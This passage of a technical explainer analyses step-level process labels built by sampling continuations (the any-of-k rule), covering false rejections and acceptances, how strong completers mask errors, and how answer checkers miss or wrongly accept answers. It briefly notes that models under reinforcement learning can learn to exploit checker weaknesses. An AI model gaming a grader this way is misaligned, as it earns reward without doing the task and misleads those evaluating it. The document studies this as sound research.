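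Overall, they report that 56.2% of the labels from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model were noisy, and 51.8% of those from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures appear to count solutions where the rule placed the first error too early or too late, so they are not false rejection rates. A false rejection can also hide a later false acceptance, because labelling stops at the first rejection. If the rule rejects a correct step 2, the solution counts as under-estimated even if the rule would have accepted a wrong step 5. On hard questions, the count of over-estimated solutions therefore understates how readily the rule accepts wrong steps.

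Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem, because a weak completer fails too often and a strong one repairs too many mistakes. They therefore run the continuation test only on questions where the completer's self-confidence is high enough, and they rescale the soft scores near the detected error to account for its ability.

Comparing completers also gives a rough idea of the noise in the labels. Yang and colleagues had two completers, built from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The hard labels agreed on 79% of the steps, so at least one label was wrong for each of the other 21%. Agreement fell as solutions got longer. Accumulating false rejections would cause this, but longer solutions also give a completer more chances to fix mistakes, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

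### When the completer cannot do a later step

More samples help only if p is above zero. If finishing the solution requires something the completer cannot do, then p = 0 and (1 − p)ᵏ = 1 for every k. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) tested the continuation method in this situation in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, always using the model that had written the solutions as the completer. They flagged a step when its soft score fell below a threshold tuned on separate data. Because they were looking for errors, they call a flagged correct step a false positive, which is a false rejection here.

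The first experiment simulates five models that each transform a list of five numbers in five steps, one of which is faulty. In four of the models, the fault occurs at random half the time. Continuations from a correct step therefore succeed at least half the time, so if eight are sampled, they would almost never all fail.

In the remaining model, step 3 goes wrong exactly when the third number after step 2 is above 150. For example, given the list 83, 48, 14, 98, 25, step 1 swaps numbers in pairs to give 48, 83, 98, 14, 25. Step 2 replaces the first three numbers with running totals and swaps the last two, giving 48, 131, 229, 25, 14. Both steps are correct, but 229 is above 150, so every continuation fails at step 3. The soft score is therefore zero after each of the three steps, although only step 3 is wrong. In the step-by-step test on this model, the method rejected every correct step.

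This is an extreme case of uneven success rates. A fault might occur at random half of the time on every list, or every time on half of the lists. The average rate is the same, but sampling more continuations helps only when the fault is random.

The next experiment uses a real model, Llama-3-8B, which has to compute 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for two whole numbers x and y below 100,000. It got the first calculation right 80% of the time, the second 98% and the third 42%, and most errors in the sum occurred when one number was large and the other small. Ton and colleagues cut the solutions after each calculation and sampled ten continuations. Only 7% of the continuations sampled after the first calculation reached the right sum, and only 6% of those sampled after the second. These figures presumably cover only solutions that ended in a wrong answer, since the model found the right sum far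 more often overall. The method flagged 86% of the correct steps as wrong.

If every correct step had a 7% success rate, all ten continuations would fail only about half of the time. But the successes were very uneven. In most of the examples that Ton and colleagues plot, no continuation succeeded from any step. Their tuned threshold could also be stricter than one success in ten, which may explain some of the difference.

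For a third experiment, they had GPT-4 rewrite solutions to GSM8K problems so that every multiplication was wrong. They did not run the continuation method on these solutions because it "fails trivially" when the completer has the same defect. In one problem, a shop gives every sixth customer a free ice cream cone, cones cost $2, and the shop has sold $100 worth. The solution correctly divides 100 by 2 to get 50 cones sold, but then computes 6 × 10 as 72 and subtracts 50 to get 22 free cones instead of 10. A completer that repeats this route and always multiplies wrongly will fail every time, so the rule will reject the correct division. But a completer could also divide 50 by 5, since there is one free cone for every five sold, which requires no multiplication. A missing skill makes rejection certain only if the completer uses that skill on every route it tries.

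If the model lacks a skill that the solution requires, its success rate is already zero after step 1. The any-of-k rule then rejects step 1 and stops, which puts the error in the wrong place even when the skill isn't needed until much later.

A stronger completer would prevent these rejections. Ton and colleagues ruled one out to keep the comparison with their own method fair, and Wang and colleagues say the most challenging case for MiPS is when the same model is both writer and completer. This case matters in practice because both MiPS and SCAN label data this way, and for the hardest problems there may be no stronger model to use.

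Ton and colleagues propose an alternative that does not need the completer to finish the problem. They train another model to predict the reference answer from a prefix, and treat a step as correct if it makes that answer more probable. In the Llama-3-8B experiment, this method flagged only 2% of the correct steps as wrong, but it caught only about half of the wrong ones, while sampling continuations caught 99%.

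### What false rejections cost

Because labelling stops at the first rejection, a false rejection also leaves all later steps unlabelled. In a correct ten-step solution with a 5% risk of false rejection at each step, the rule marks 7.6 steps correct on average, marks 0.4 wrong and never reaches the other 2, so almost a quarter of the correct labels are lost. The losses are greatest on hard problems, where the completer fails most often. Ding and colleagues leave out low-confidence questions, which avoids bad labels but leaves fewer labels for hard problems.

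When a solution contains a mistake, falsely rejecting an earlier step hides it. Suppose the first real error is at step 7 and the rule wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps. There is then a 26% chance that it rejects at least one of the six correct steps before the error. If it does, the training data label a correct step as the error and leave the real error unlabeled. False rejections can also cause unnecessary changes when a system uses step scores to decide what to revise. Havrilla and colleagues found that models trained on single outcomes were too pessimistic, which led to excessive revision of valid solutions.

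False rejections are also harder to detect than false acceptances. A reader can often see in the text where a continuation repaired a wrong step, but, as Xie and colleagues point out, a failure after a correct step gives no evidence about whether the step was wrong. To correct such labels, they use the process reward model they are training. Where its score differs from a label by more than a set amount, they replace the label with the score and train again. They justify this by saying that their filter for self-correction leaves little noise. However, with the completer they used for their training data, the filtered labels agreed with human labels only 69% of the time.

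False rejections fall repeatedly on the same kinds of step, so they don't partly cancel out over a large training set as random label mistakes would. If a completer has a success rate of 0.01 after a certain kind of correct step, any-of-8 labels mark such steps correct only about 8% of the time. A process reward model that learned to predict the labels perfectly would give these steps a score of about 0.08. They could be the opening steps of hard problems, or steps in a valid but unusual method that the completer rarely finishes. Reinforcement learning with those scores would discourage a model from using that method, even if the model could complete it.

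## Why wrong steps get accepted

The any-of-k rule accepts a wrong step if even one continuation from it ends in the reference answer. If a single continuation does so with probability q, all k fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so:

P(false acceptance) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Success rate q after a wrong step | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 7.7% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
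| 0.3 | 30% | 94% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

While kq is small, the result is close to kq, so doubling the number of samples roughly doubles the risk.

Average success rates are misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. If half of the wrong steps have q = 0 and half have q = 0.1, the rule at k = 8 accepts 28% of them, while applying the formula to the mean of 0.05 gives 34%. Applying the formula to the mean gives an upper limit on the false acceptance rate. The mean itself is a lower limit, because k continuations are at least as likely to contain a success as one.

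After the rule accepts a wrong step, labelling continues to the next step. The new prefix still contains the mistake, and the rule accepts it if any of k new continuations reaches the right answer. If k = 8 and q stays at 0.05 from the first wrong step onward, the rule accepts that step 34% of the time, and both that step and the next one 11% of the time. If it then rejects a later step, the training data mark the real mistake as correct and the later step as the first error.

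The any-of-k rule is especially likely to accept a faulty step when the solution containing it still reaches the right answer. The model that wrote the solution has already got from that step to the right answer once, so if it also serves as the completer, it will probably do so again in some of the continuations. In ProcessBench, about half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems contained a faulty step.

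### How a wrong step leads to the right answer

A completer can correct the mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) includes a problem that asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of the number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted a false claim about multiples of 9 into a model's reasoning. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the problem statement and set up the correct equation.

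The completer can also ignore the wrong step. In the polynomial problem, the false claim that the known roots add up to 7 does no damage because nothing later depends on it. Even when a step matters, the completer can solve the problem again from the beginning without mentioning the mistake. Memory makes this easier, since a completer that remembers a problem could produce its answer after almost any prefix. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding silent corrections, where a model makes an error in one step and fixes it later without acknowledging it, only on problems the model had probably seen in training.

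Sometimes a later mistake cancels an earlier one. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science, and included some of its faulty solutions. In one, Minerva correctly writes the geometric mean of two numbers as √(2700 · 75). It then rewrites 2700 as 30 · 30, which loses a factor of 3, and splits 75 into 5 · 15. In the last line it takes the square root of 5 · 15 to be 15, which would be right only if the missing 3 were still there. The final answer, 450, is correct, so a continuation like this one would get the faulty rewriting accepted.

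Finally, the completer can guess. In another Minerva problem, Arnold waters his cactus plants every 9 days and feeds them every 60 days. He last did both on a Tuesday, and the task is to find the weekday on which he will next do both. The least common multiple of 9 and 60 is 180, so the answer is Sunday. Minerva took the multiple to be 90, did some more arithmetic that makes no sense, and also answered Sunday. A completer that picks a weekday at random has a one in seven chance of being right, and the chance that at least one of eight guesses is right is 71%. With four answer options, that chance is 90%. For a whole number between 0 and 999, it is only 0.8% if all the numbers are equally likely.

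Some answers are usually more common than others, which makes them easier to guess. In the olympiad problems that von Recum and colleagues started from, the 20 most common answers made up 53% of all answers, so they kept at most 20 problems with any one answer. Some labelling pipelines take similar precautions. The Athena project, described next, turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to discourage guessing.

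### Two completers and the number 133

In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate how the label can depend on the completer. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. With the squares written as x² and y², the solution correctly gives (x + y)(x − y) = 133. It then factors 133 as 13 × 10, which is 130, and concludes that x + y = 13 and x − y = 10.

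The weak completer uses these equations as given. It solves them to get x = 23/2 and y = 3/2, then adds the squares incorrectly, getting 529/4 instead of 538/4. The reference answer is 205, so this continuation fails and correctly counts against the step.

The strong completer rejects the false factorisation because x and y would not be whole numbers, but its continuation never mentions that 13 × 10 is not 133. The completer goes back to 133 and finds the factor pairs 133 × 1 and 19 × 7. The second pair gives x = 13 and y = 6, and 169 + 36 = 205. This one continuation is enough for the any-of-k rule to accept the false factorisation.

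Reasoning models are trained to behave like the strong completer. They write long solutions in which they check earlier work, drop approaches that fail and try others. This makes them better at solving problems, but they also fail less often after a wrong step, so their continuations are worse at exposing it. Von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to detect expressions of doubt in the reasoning of such models. Doubt appeared in about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning, and much more often just after an inserted error or irrelevant passage. It faded within about five sentences, so the models seem to deal with a disturbance quickly and then carry on.

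### How often models recover

The rates of 0.01 and 0.05 in the table are far too low for current reasoning models. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) measured how often models recover from their own mistakes. For each of three Qwen3 models, they took 50 solutions in which two stronger models both found an error, and cut each solution shortly after the error. The same model then continued each cut solution four times with its thinking mode on. A continuation counted as a recovery only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution.

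The 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered in 48.5% of continuations, the 4-billion model in 66%, and the 8-billion model in 63%. By the limits given above, the any-of-k rule with k = 8 would accept between 48.5% and 99.5% of these wrong prefixes with the smallest model as completer, and between 63% and 99.96% with the largest. The rate depends on how evenly the recoveries are spread over the prefixes. The rate could also be higher than these figures suggest, because the rule counts right answers reached by guessing or through errors that cancel out, which Qiu and Agarwal excluded.

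When the models were given a worked solution to the problem, recovery rose to 74.5% for the smallest model and 88.5% for the other two. But in a separate test, even with the worked solution, the models identified only 13% to 25.5% of faulty prefixes as faulty, partly because unreadable verdicts counted as wrong. A model can evidently recover from an error that it would not identify if asked, perhaps by solving the problem again from the start.

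The experiment by von Recum and colleagues used planted errors and was much larger. They took problems that all nine of their reasoning models could solve and cut each model's correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each cut they made one of seven changes, such as adding a plausible but wrong step written by another model. The original model then continued the reasoning eight times. One of their measures was whether at least one of the eight continuations reached the right answer, which is the any-of-k rule with k = 8. On mathematics problems, most models scored close to the maximum even on a stricter measure requiring at least five right answers out of eight.

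On a set of logic problems with a wrong step placed 30% of the way through, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still answered correctly 63.4% of the time. The other eight ranged from 94.2% to 99.8%. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each, the smallest model fell to 45.6%, while the two best still answered correctly 99.1% of the time. If one of those two served as the completer, the any-of-k rule would accept almost every wrong step of this kind.

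These rates probably overstate how often models recover from ordinary mistakes. The models could already solve every problem, and some of the logic tasks have only two possible answers. Some of the planted steps may also be correct. In the paper's example for the two-digit problem above, the planted step is that the new number equals both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which is true and gives the right answer, 64. The lower rates that Qiu and Agarwal found for real mistakes are a better guide to labelling, though they come from only 50 prefixes per model.

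Recovery also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones on solutions with at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models still reached the right answer two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, which the paper describes as a pattern-matching task, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often, at 24.5%. Training a model to reflect therefore raises q on the kind of problem for which step labels are most useful, but not on every task.

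### Discounting continuations that correct the step

One remedy is the filter by Xie and colleagues described earlier, which counts a successful continuation as a failure if it explicitly corrects the step under review. In the 133 example, the strong completer corrects x + y = 13 and x − y = 10, so its continuation would count as a failure and the label would be right.

Xie and colleagues tested the filter with seven completers, and agreement with human labels rose for all of them. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the filter, the gain was about 7 percentage points for general-purpose completers with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but only 1.4 points for the smallest completer specialized for mathematics. A filter twice as large did not consistently do better.

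The filter also improved the process reward model trained on the labels, raising its average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. Almost all the improvement came from solutions that contained an error. On MATH, the model located the first error in 41.9% of these, up from 21.5%, while its accuracy on error-free solutions hardly changed (from 77.8% to 78.5%). This is the pattern to expect if the filter mainly removes false acceptances. The additional training method, which replaces suspect labels with the model's own scores, raised average F1 to 57.4.

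The filter misses any success that involves no explicit correction, and Qiu and Agarwal's results suggest that models often recover without recognising the error. The filter could also throw out valid successes, because reasoning models express doubt about correct steps too. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, a model responds to a correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct", which a filter could mistake for a correction.

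Yang and colleagues conclude that sampling continuations is unsuitable for judging steps in long, self-correcting solutions, so they used a direct judge instead. To compare the two methods, they labelled about a million steps by sampling eight continuations from each, using a completer they had trained on long reflective solutions. This took about 23,000 A100 GPU hours. They then trained one process reward model on these labels and another on the direct judge's labels for the same solutions.

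Each model picked the best of 64 candidate solutions for each of 500 MATH problems. When the candidates came from the Qwen model that had written the training solutions, the picks were right 78.6% of the time with direct labels and 76.0% with continuation labels. With candidates from a Llama model, the figures were 51.8% and 43.6%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the direct labels' advantage comes from avoiding false acceptances, because direct labelling also avoids the false rejections that a failing completer causes.

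### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues checked how often Minerva's pass@k successes came from faulty reasoning. They sampled 256 solutions per MATH problem from the 62-billion-parameter version. For 2,000 problems, at least one solution had the right answer but the most common answer was wrong. For 270 of these problems, exactly one solution had the right answer, and the researchers read 25 of those solutions by hand.

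Of the 25 solutions, eleven were fully correct, and four more were correct but skipped steps. Four used a wrong method, four contained a smaller mistake, and two had the right answer to a problem whose diagram the model could not have read properly. The paper gives the false positive rate as "roughly 30%", although the last three groups add up to 10 of 25, or 40%. Both figures are uncertain because the sample is so small. In a separate sample of single solutions to random problems, about 8% of the right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 30% at the highest difficulty level.

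The researchers read solutions that were the only success for their problem because they expected false positives to be most common there. False positives should likewise be most common among steps accepted on a single successful continuation. With k = 8, a correct step with p = 0.5 produces exactly one success about 3% of the time, while a wrong step with q = 0.05 does so 28% of the time.

A newer metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* to settle a dispute about what models learn when they are rewarded for right answers. Models trained this way do better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up on pass@k when given enough attempts. Some researchers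 concluded that the training only makes existing solutions more likely. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the right answers base models find after many attempts come from wrong or incomplete reasoning. They had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each chain of thought, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Under the new metric, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

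This result depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges, including the original one, on 720 correct solutions and edited copies of them. In one set of copies, they changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer unchanged. The original judge accepted 90% of the clean solutions and 92% of the altered ones. The two larger judges accepted 93% and 98% of the clean solutions, and the same shares of the altered ones. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The larger judges rejected many solutions with a wrong final answer, but they did so less often when the reasoning had been edited to agree with that answer.

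The audit also found that the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a current one. Newer models may reach fewer right answers by bad reasoning, but a judge that misses errors would also produce a small gap, so the metric can't distinguish the two explanations. The edits are a somewhat artificial test, since changing a number that no later step uses is more like a typo than a bad argument. Even so, they show that a judge's approval is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

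The any-of-k rule could likewise require sound reasoning from each successful continuation. But a judge that could reliably assess the whole chain, including the prefix, would already have assessed the step, so there would be little reason to sample continuations. The filter by Xie and colleagues requires less of the judge, which only has to detect whether a later passage corrects the step.

### What a stronger completer changes

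A stronger completer usually raises both p and q, so it rejects fewer correct steps but can accept more wrong ones. The figures below are invented to illustrate the size of the effect, with k = 8 and 80% of the dataset's steps correct.

| Completer | p | q | False rejections | False acceptances | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.01 | 43% | 7.7% | 64% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.3 | below 0.0001% | 94% | 81% |

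The strong completer's labels are barely more useful for finding mistakes than accepting every step without sampling, even though the strong completer clearly gets a larger share of labels right. Accepting every step would label 80% of them correctly.

Overall accuracy is hard to interpret when comparing completers. In the Athena project, Wang and colleagues labelled solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, where correct steps outnumber wrong ones. Labels from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were right 78.2% of the time, and those from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 83.4%. The stronger completer made fewer errors in total, but these figures don't show whether it accepted more of the wrong steps. Wang and colleagues use both completers and keep only the labels on which the two models agree.

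Results from von Recum and colleagues suggest that recovery depends mostly on the completer and much less on which model wrote the prefix. They disturbed one model's reasoning and had the same model or another continue it, counting a case as a success if at least five of eight continuations were right. When the disturbed reasoning came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that model succeeded in 65.3% of cases, while QwQ-32B, a much stronger model, succeeded in 97.1%. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's disturbed reasoning, it succeeded in only 67.1%. Using a strong model to label a weak model's solutions is therefore likely to hide many of the weak model's mistakes. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that errors detected late clustered on questions that their stronger Qwen completer usually solved.

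A strong completer's continuations can still help distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues assume that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. They prove that, under this assumption and with enough samples, rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more likely, even though some incorrect reasoning is also rewarded. The strong completer in the table meets the corresponding condition for steps, since it succeeds 90% of the time after a correct step and 30% after a wrong one. On average, the soft score preserves this 60-percentage-point difference. The any-of-k rule with k = 8 reduces it to about 6 points, because it accepts nearly all correct steps and 94% of wrong ones.

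## Errors in extracting and comparing answers

The success rates p and q describe what the completer writes, but a step's label also depends on the answer checker, which must find the final answer in a long text, remove differences of notation, and compare the result with the reference answer. If the checker fails to recognize a right answer, a correct step loses one of its k chances to pass, but accepting a single wrong answer is enough to pass a wrong step.

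### One continuation through the checker

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give an example of a miss. The problem is to find β, given that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The reference answer is π/4. A model answered 45°, which is the same angle, but a rule-based checker marked it wrong. A continuation that ends with 45° in a box could be marked wrong in the same way.

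The checker first has to locate the answer, usually by looking for a box or another marker. Some checkers fall back on the last number in the text. If the continuation had stated β = 45° in a sentence without a box, a checker with no fallback would have found nothing. The same happens when a continuation hits its length limit before reaching an answer, or when a high temperature garbles its ending. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) sampled 800 answers to multiple-choice science questions and could not extract an option letter from 107 of them, 98 of which were empty.

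A text can also contain several candidate answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, describe a two-part problem that asks for a maximum and the points where it occurs. In all eight attempts, Qwen3-8B put the right maximum in one box and the right set of points in another. The checker read only the last box and scored the model 0 out of 8. Reading only the first candidate can also cause errors. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a test of instruction following in which the extractor took the first answer tag in each response. Some models had quoted the instructions before answering, so the extractor picked up the quotation. This affected at least 7,581 scored rows.

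Extraction can also produce false matches. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a problem whose answer is 2 and a model that responds, "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". The model's answer is 9, but the extractor returns 2 and the checker accepts it.

Next, the checker normalises the extracted text by removing spaces, dollar signs and variations in typesetting. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, did not treat two LaTeX commands for the fraction 1/4 as equal, although they differ only in display style. Math-Verify and a second grader both rejected the answer C because the reference was (C). Normalising too much can also cause errors, because a checker that deletes all units will match 3 hours with 3 minutes.

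The last task is to test equivalence. A plain text comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, but a program that evaluates both expressions does not. The angle problem is harder because 45 and π/4 are different numbers and match only if the checker tracks the units. Order can also cause errors. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, list a case where the reference answer is the pairs (6,3), (9,3), (9,5) and (54,5), and the checker rejected the same four pairs because the model gave them in a different order. Ignoring order everywhere would fix this case, but it would also treat the points (6,3) and (3,6) as equal.

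No single rounding rule suits every problem either. Xu and colleagues accept 85.71 where the reference is 600/7, which is reasonable only if the problem allows approximations. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) includes a grading prompt that instructs a language model to accept numbers that agree after rounding to one decimal place. Taken literally, this rule would accept 0 where the reference is 0.04.

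Finally, the reference answer itself can be wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, the largest palindrome that meets the conditions is 49,894, but the dataset gives 4884. Qwen3-8B found the correct number in all eight attempts. With a wrong reference, the rule can reject correct steps, and it also favours steps that lead to the same mistake. In the polynomial problem, three continuations from the correct first step ended in 24, 24 and 20. If the dataset had given 20 as the reference, the rule would still have accepted the step, but only because of the continuation that went wrong.

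### How checker errors change the label

Suppose the checker misses each right answer with probability e, independently of the others. A continuation from a correct step then counts as a success with probability p(1 − e), so:

P(false rejection) = (1 − p(1 − e))ᵏ

With p = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the success rate falls to 0.08, and the false rejection rate at k = 8 rises from 43% to 51%. Taking ten samples instead of eight brings it back to 43%. In general, taking about k/(1 − e) samples instead of k makes up for the misses. The checker also misses some correct answers reached after wrong steps, so with q = 0.05, the false acceptance rate at k = 8 falls from 34% to 28%.

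More samples do not help if the checker misses every right answer to a problem, for example because it cannot parse the reference answer. The table compares two checkers, each of which misses 20% of right answers, on correct steps with p = 0.1.

| Checker | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misses | 90% | 43% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Misses 20% of right answers at random | 92% | 51% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
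| Misses every right answer on 20% of problems | 92% | 54% | 23% | 20% |

The two faulty checkers perform the same at k = 1, so a benchmark of single answers would give them the same score. At k = 64, one rejects 0.5% of correct steps and the other rejects 20%.

In practice, misses seem to be largely systematic. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and examined the 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both labelled 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, as correct. A manual check of 200 such cases found one error. The 87,000 misses came from 40,000 problems, or about 2.2 per affected problem. If the misses had been spread independently over all the responses, the average would have been about 1.1.

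Xu and colleagues also measured how often all eight samples for a problem fail. Early in a reinforcement learning run on hard problems, the rule-based checker found no right answer among the eight for 50% of the problems. When language models rechecked the answers, the figure fell to 35%, so about three in ten of the groups that seemed to fail entirely contained a right answer. These samples started from the problem alone, but the same checking error would cause an any-of-8 rule to label a correct step as wrong.

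False matches have the opposite effect. Suppose no continuation from a wrong step reaches the right answer, but the checker accepts each wrong answer as a match with probability f. The step then passes with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, which is the earlier formula for false acceptance with f in place of q. At k = 64, a checker with f = 0.01 would pass 47% of such steps, although it may be adequate for grading single answers.

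*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) combines both kinds of error in one formula for the chance that a checker accepts a sample, which for a continuation from a wrong step is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)f. With q = 0.01 and a perfect checker, the rule at k = 8 accepts 7.7% of wrong steps. With e = 0.1 and f = 0.04, it accepts 33%, mostly because the checker accepts wrong answers.

These calculations assume that false matches are independent, which is doubtful. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Those judges were choosing among candidate solutions at test time, so the figure may be lower for a checker that can see the reference answer. But continuations from the same wrong step often end in the same wrong answer, and a checker that accepts it once will probably accept it every time. For a given average f,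 this clustering lets fewer wrong steps pass than the formula predicts, but those that pass can have high soft scores.

### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were right, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the share of right answers that each checker missed on MATH, on a harder set of mathematics problems called Skywork-OR1, and on a set covering other subjects, such as physics and finance.

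| Rule-based checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The Verl checker mostly compares text, while the other two can parse mathematical notation. Huang and colleagues also ran Math-Verify on answers from models of different strength. It missed more correct answers from the stronger models, and they attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve. A better completer can therefore raise both p and e.

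When these checkers accepted an answer, it was right at least 98% of the time. This is their precision, which does not directly give f, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify had a precision of 98.8% and accepted 87.7% of the right answers. That puts f at about 1% if half of the answers in the test were right, and about 4% if four-fifths were. After a wrong step, most continuations end in wrong answers, so the any-of-k rule depends much more on f than on precision.

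Wang and colleagues compared their own rule-based checker, which includes Math-Verify, with GPT-5.5 on 997 responses. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the rules rejected, and rejected only one that the rules accepted. One of the researchers examined 40 of the 127 without seeing either verdict. Six ended too early to judge. In 24 of the other 34, the error came from the rules or a defective reference answer, and in the remaining 10 GPT-5.5 had been too lenient.

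Extrapolating to all 127 disagreements puts the rules at fault in about 87 and GPT-5.5 in about 40. Wang and colleagues report these as 8.7% and 4.0% of all responses, which understates how often the rules missed right answers. Only about 255 of the responses were right, if the cases with defective references count as right, so the rules missed roughly a third of them. GPT-5.5 accepted about 5% of the wrong answers. At k = 8, a 5% false match rate would make the any-of-k rule accept about a third of the wrong steps from which no continuation succeeds.

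In eight of GPT-5.5's ten errors, the response stopped in the middle of its reasoning and GPT-5.5 gave it credit anyway. Rejecting unfinished responses before they reach the model would lower its false match rate to about 1%, although this estimate is based on very few cases.

Whole-number answers are much easier to compare. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam problems, reports that rules and a language-model judge disagreed on only 0.7% of the answers the rules could extract. However, the rules could extract an answer from only 74% of the 95,072 runs with whole-number reference answers. Choosing problems with simple answers therefore removes most comparison errors but not extraction errors.

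Another way to test a checker is to give it constructed answers that are known to be right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues tested their grader, the open model gpt-oss-20b, on 473 cases from three benchmarks. It accepted all 197 right answers and rejected all 176 wrong ones, including whole numbers that were off by one. Its only errors were to accept 3 of 100 empty answers. Empty outputs are common enough for this to matter, but a program can reject them before grading, as Gupta and colleagues' pipeline does.

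The perfect score on right answers came mostly from easy cases, which were exact copies of the reference answer (option letters or text) or copies with added punctuation. Only 18 of the MATH cases varied the notation or spacing. Although the grader got all 18 right, its miss rate on such answers could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. On actual outputs, Gupta and colleagues could check the grader mechanically in 72 of 105 cases, and it was right in all of them. The other 33 were free-form answers, for which a grader is most useful and most likely to fail.

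### Sending only rejected answers to a language model

Since rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but reject many right ones, several groups use a language model only to recheck the rejections. For MathCAMPS, Mishra and colleagues had Llama-3 70B extract the final answer again from each response the rules had marked wrong. This step cannot lower a model's score, and they found only a handful of false matches from either extraction method. Extraction does not require the reference answer, and leaving it out of the prompt keeps it from biasing the extraction.

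Other versions also let the model decide whether the answers are equivalent. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), GPT-5.2 first checks whether a rejected response is complete and extracts its answer, then compares the answer with the reference in a separate prompt. Checking for completeness guards against the error that GPT-5.5 made most often in Wang and colleagues' test. Xu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck rejections, and it added only 6% overhead to reinforcement learning. When Huang and colleagues added a model of that size to Math-Verify, the share of correct answers it accepted on the four mathematics sets rose from about 93% to 96%, while precision fell from about 99% to 98%.

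Rechecking takes even less compute with the any-of-k rule. If the rules have already matched one continuation, the hard label is 1 regardless of the others, so the language model only needs to recheck steps for which the rules rejected all k continuations. A soft score requires rechecking every rejected continuation. But the steps sent to the model include all the wrong steps that the rules correctly rejected, and each gives the model k chances to make a false match. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the second stage turns 7.7% of these correct rejections into false acceptances at k = 8.

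This is why the choice of checker model matters. When Huang and colleagues gave checkers meaningless symbols as answers, such as a single opening bracket, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44.4% of them and Qwen2.5-72B only 0.4%. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit such weaknesses. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only rules when the checker supplies training rewards, although it uses a language model to recheck rejected answers when scoring a physics benchmark. A completer that only labels steps is not rewarded for fooling the checker, so exploitation is less of a concern, but the completer can still produce an empty or garbled ending by accident.

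### Auditing a checker

An error rate measured on one dataset may not apply to another, so anyone who labels steps should audit the checker on their own continuations. A small sample can reveal a large fault. The audit that found the extractor taking the wrong answer tag examined 10 to 20 failed responses in each of nine instruction categories.

1. Save the full text of every continuation, the answer that the checker extracted, and its reason for any rejection. Also record whether the continuation hit the length limit.

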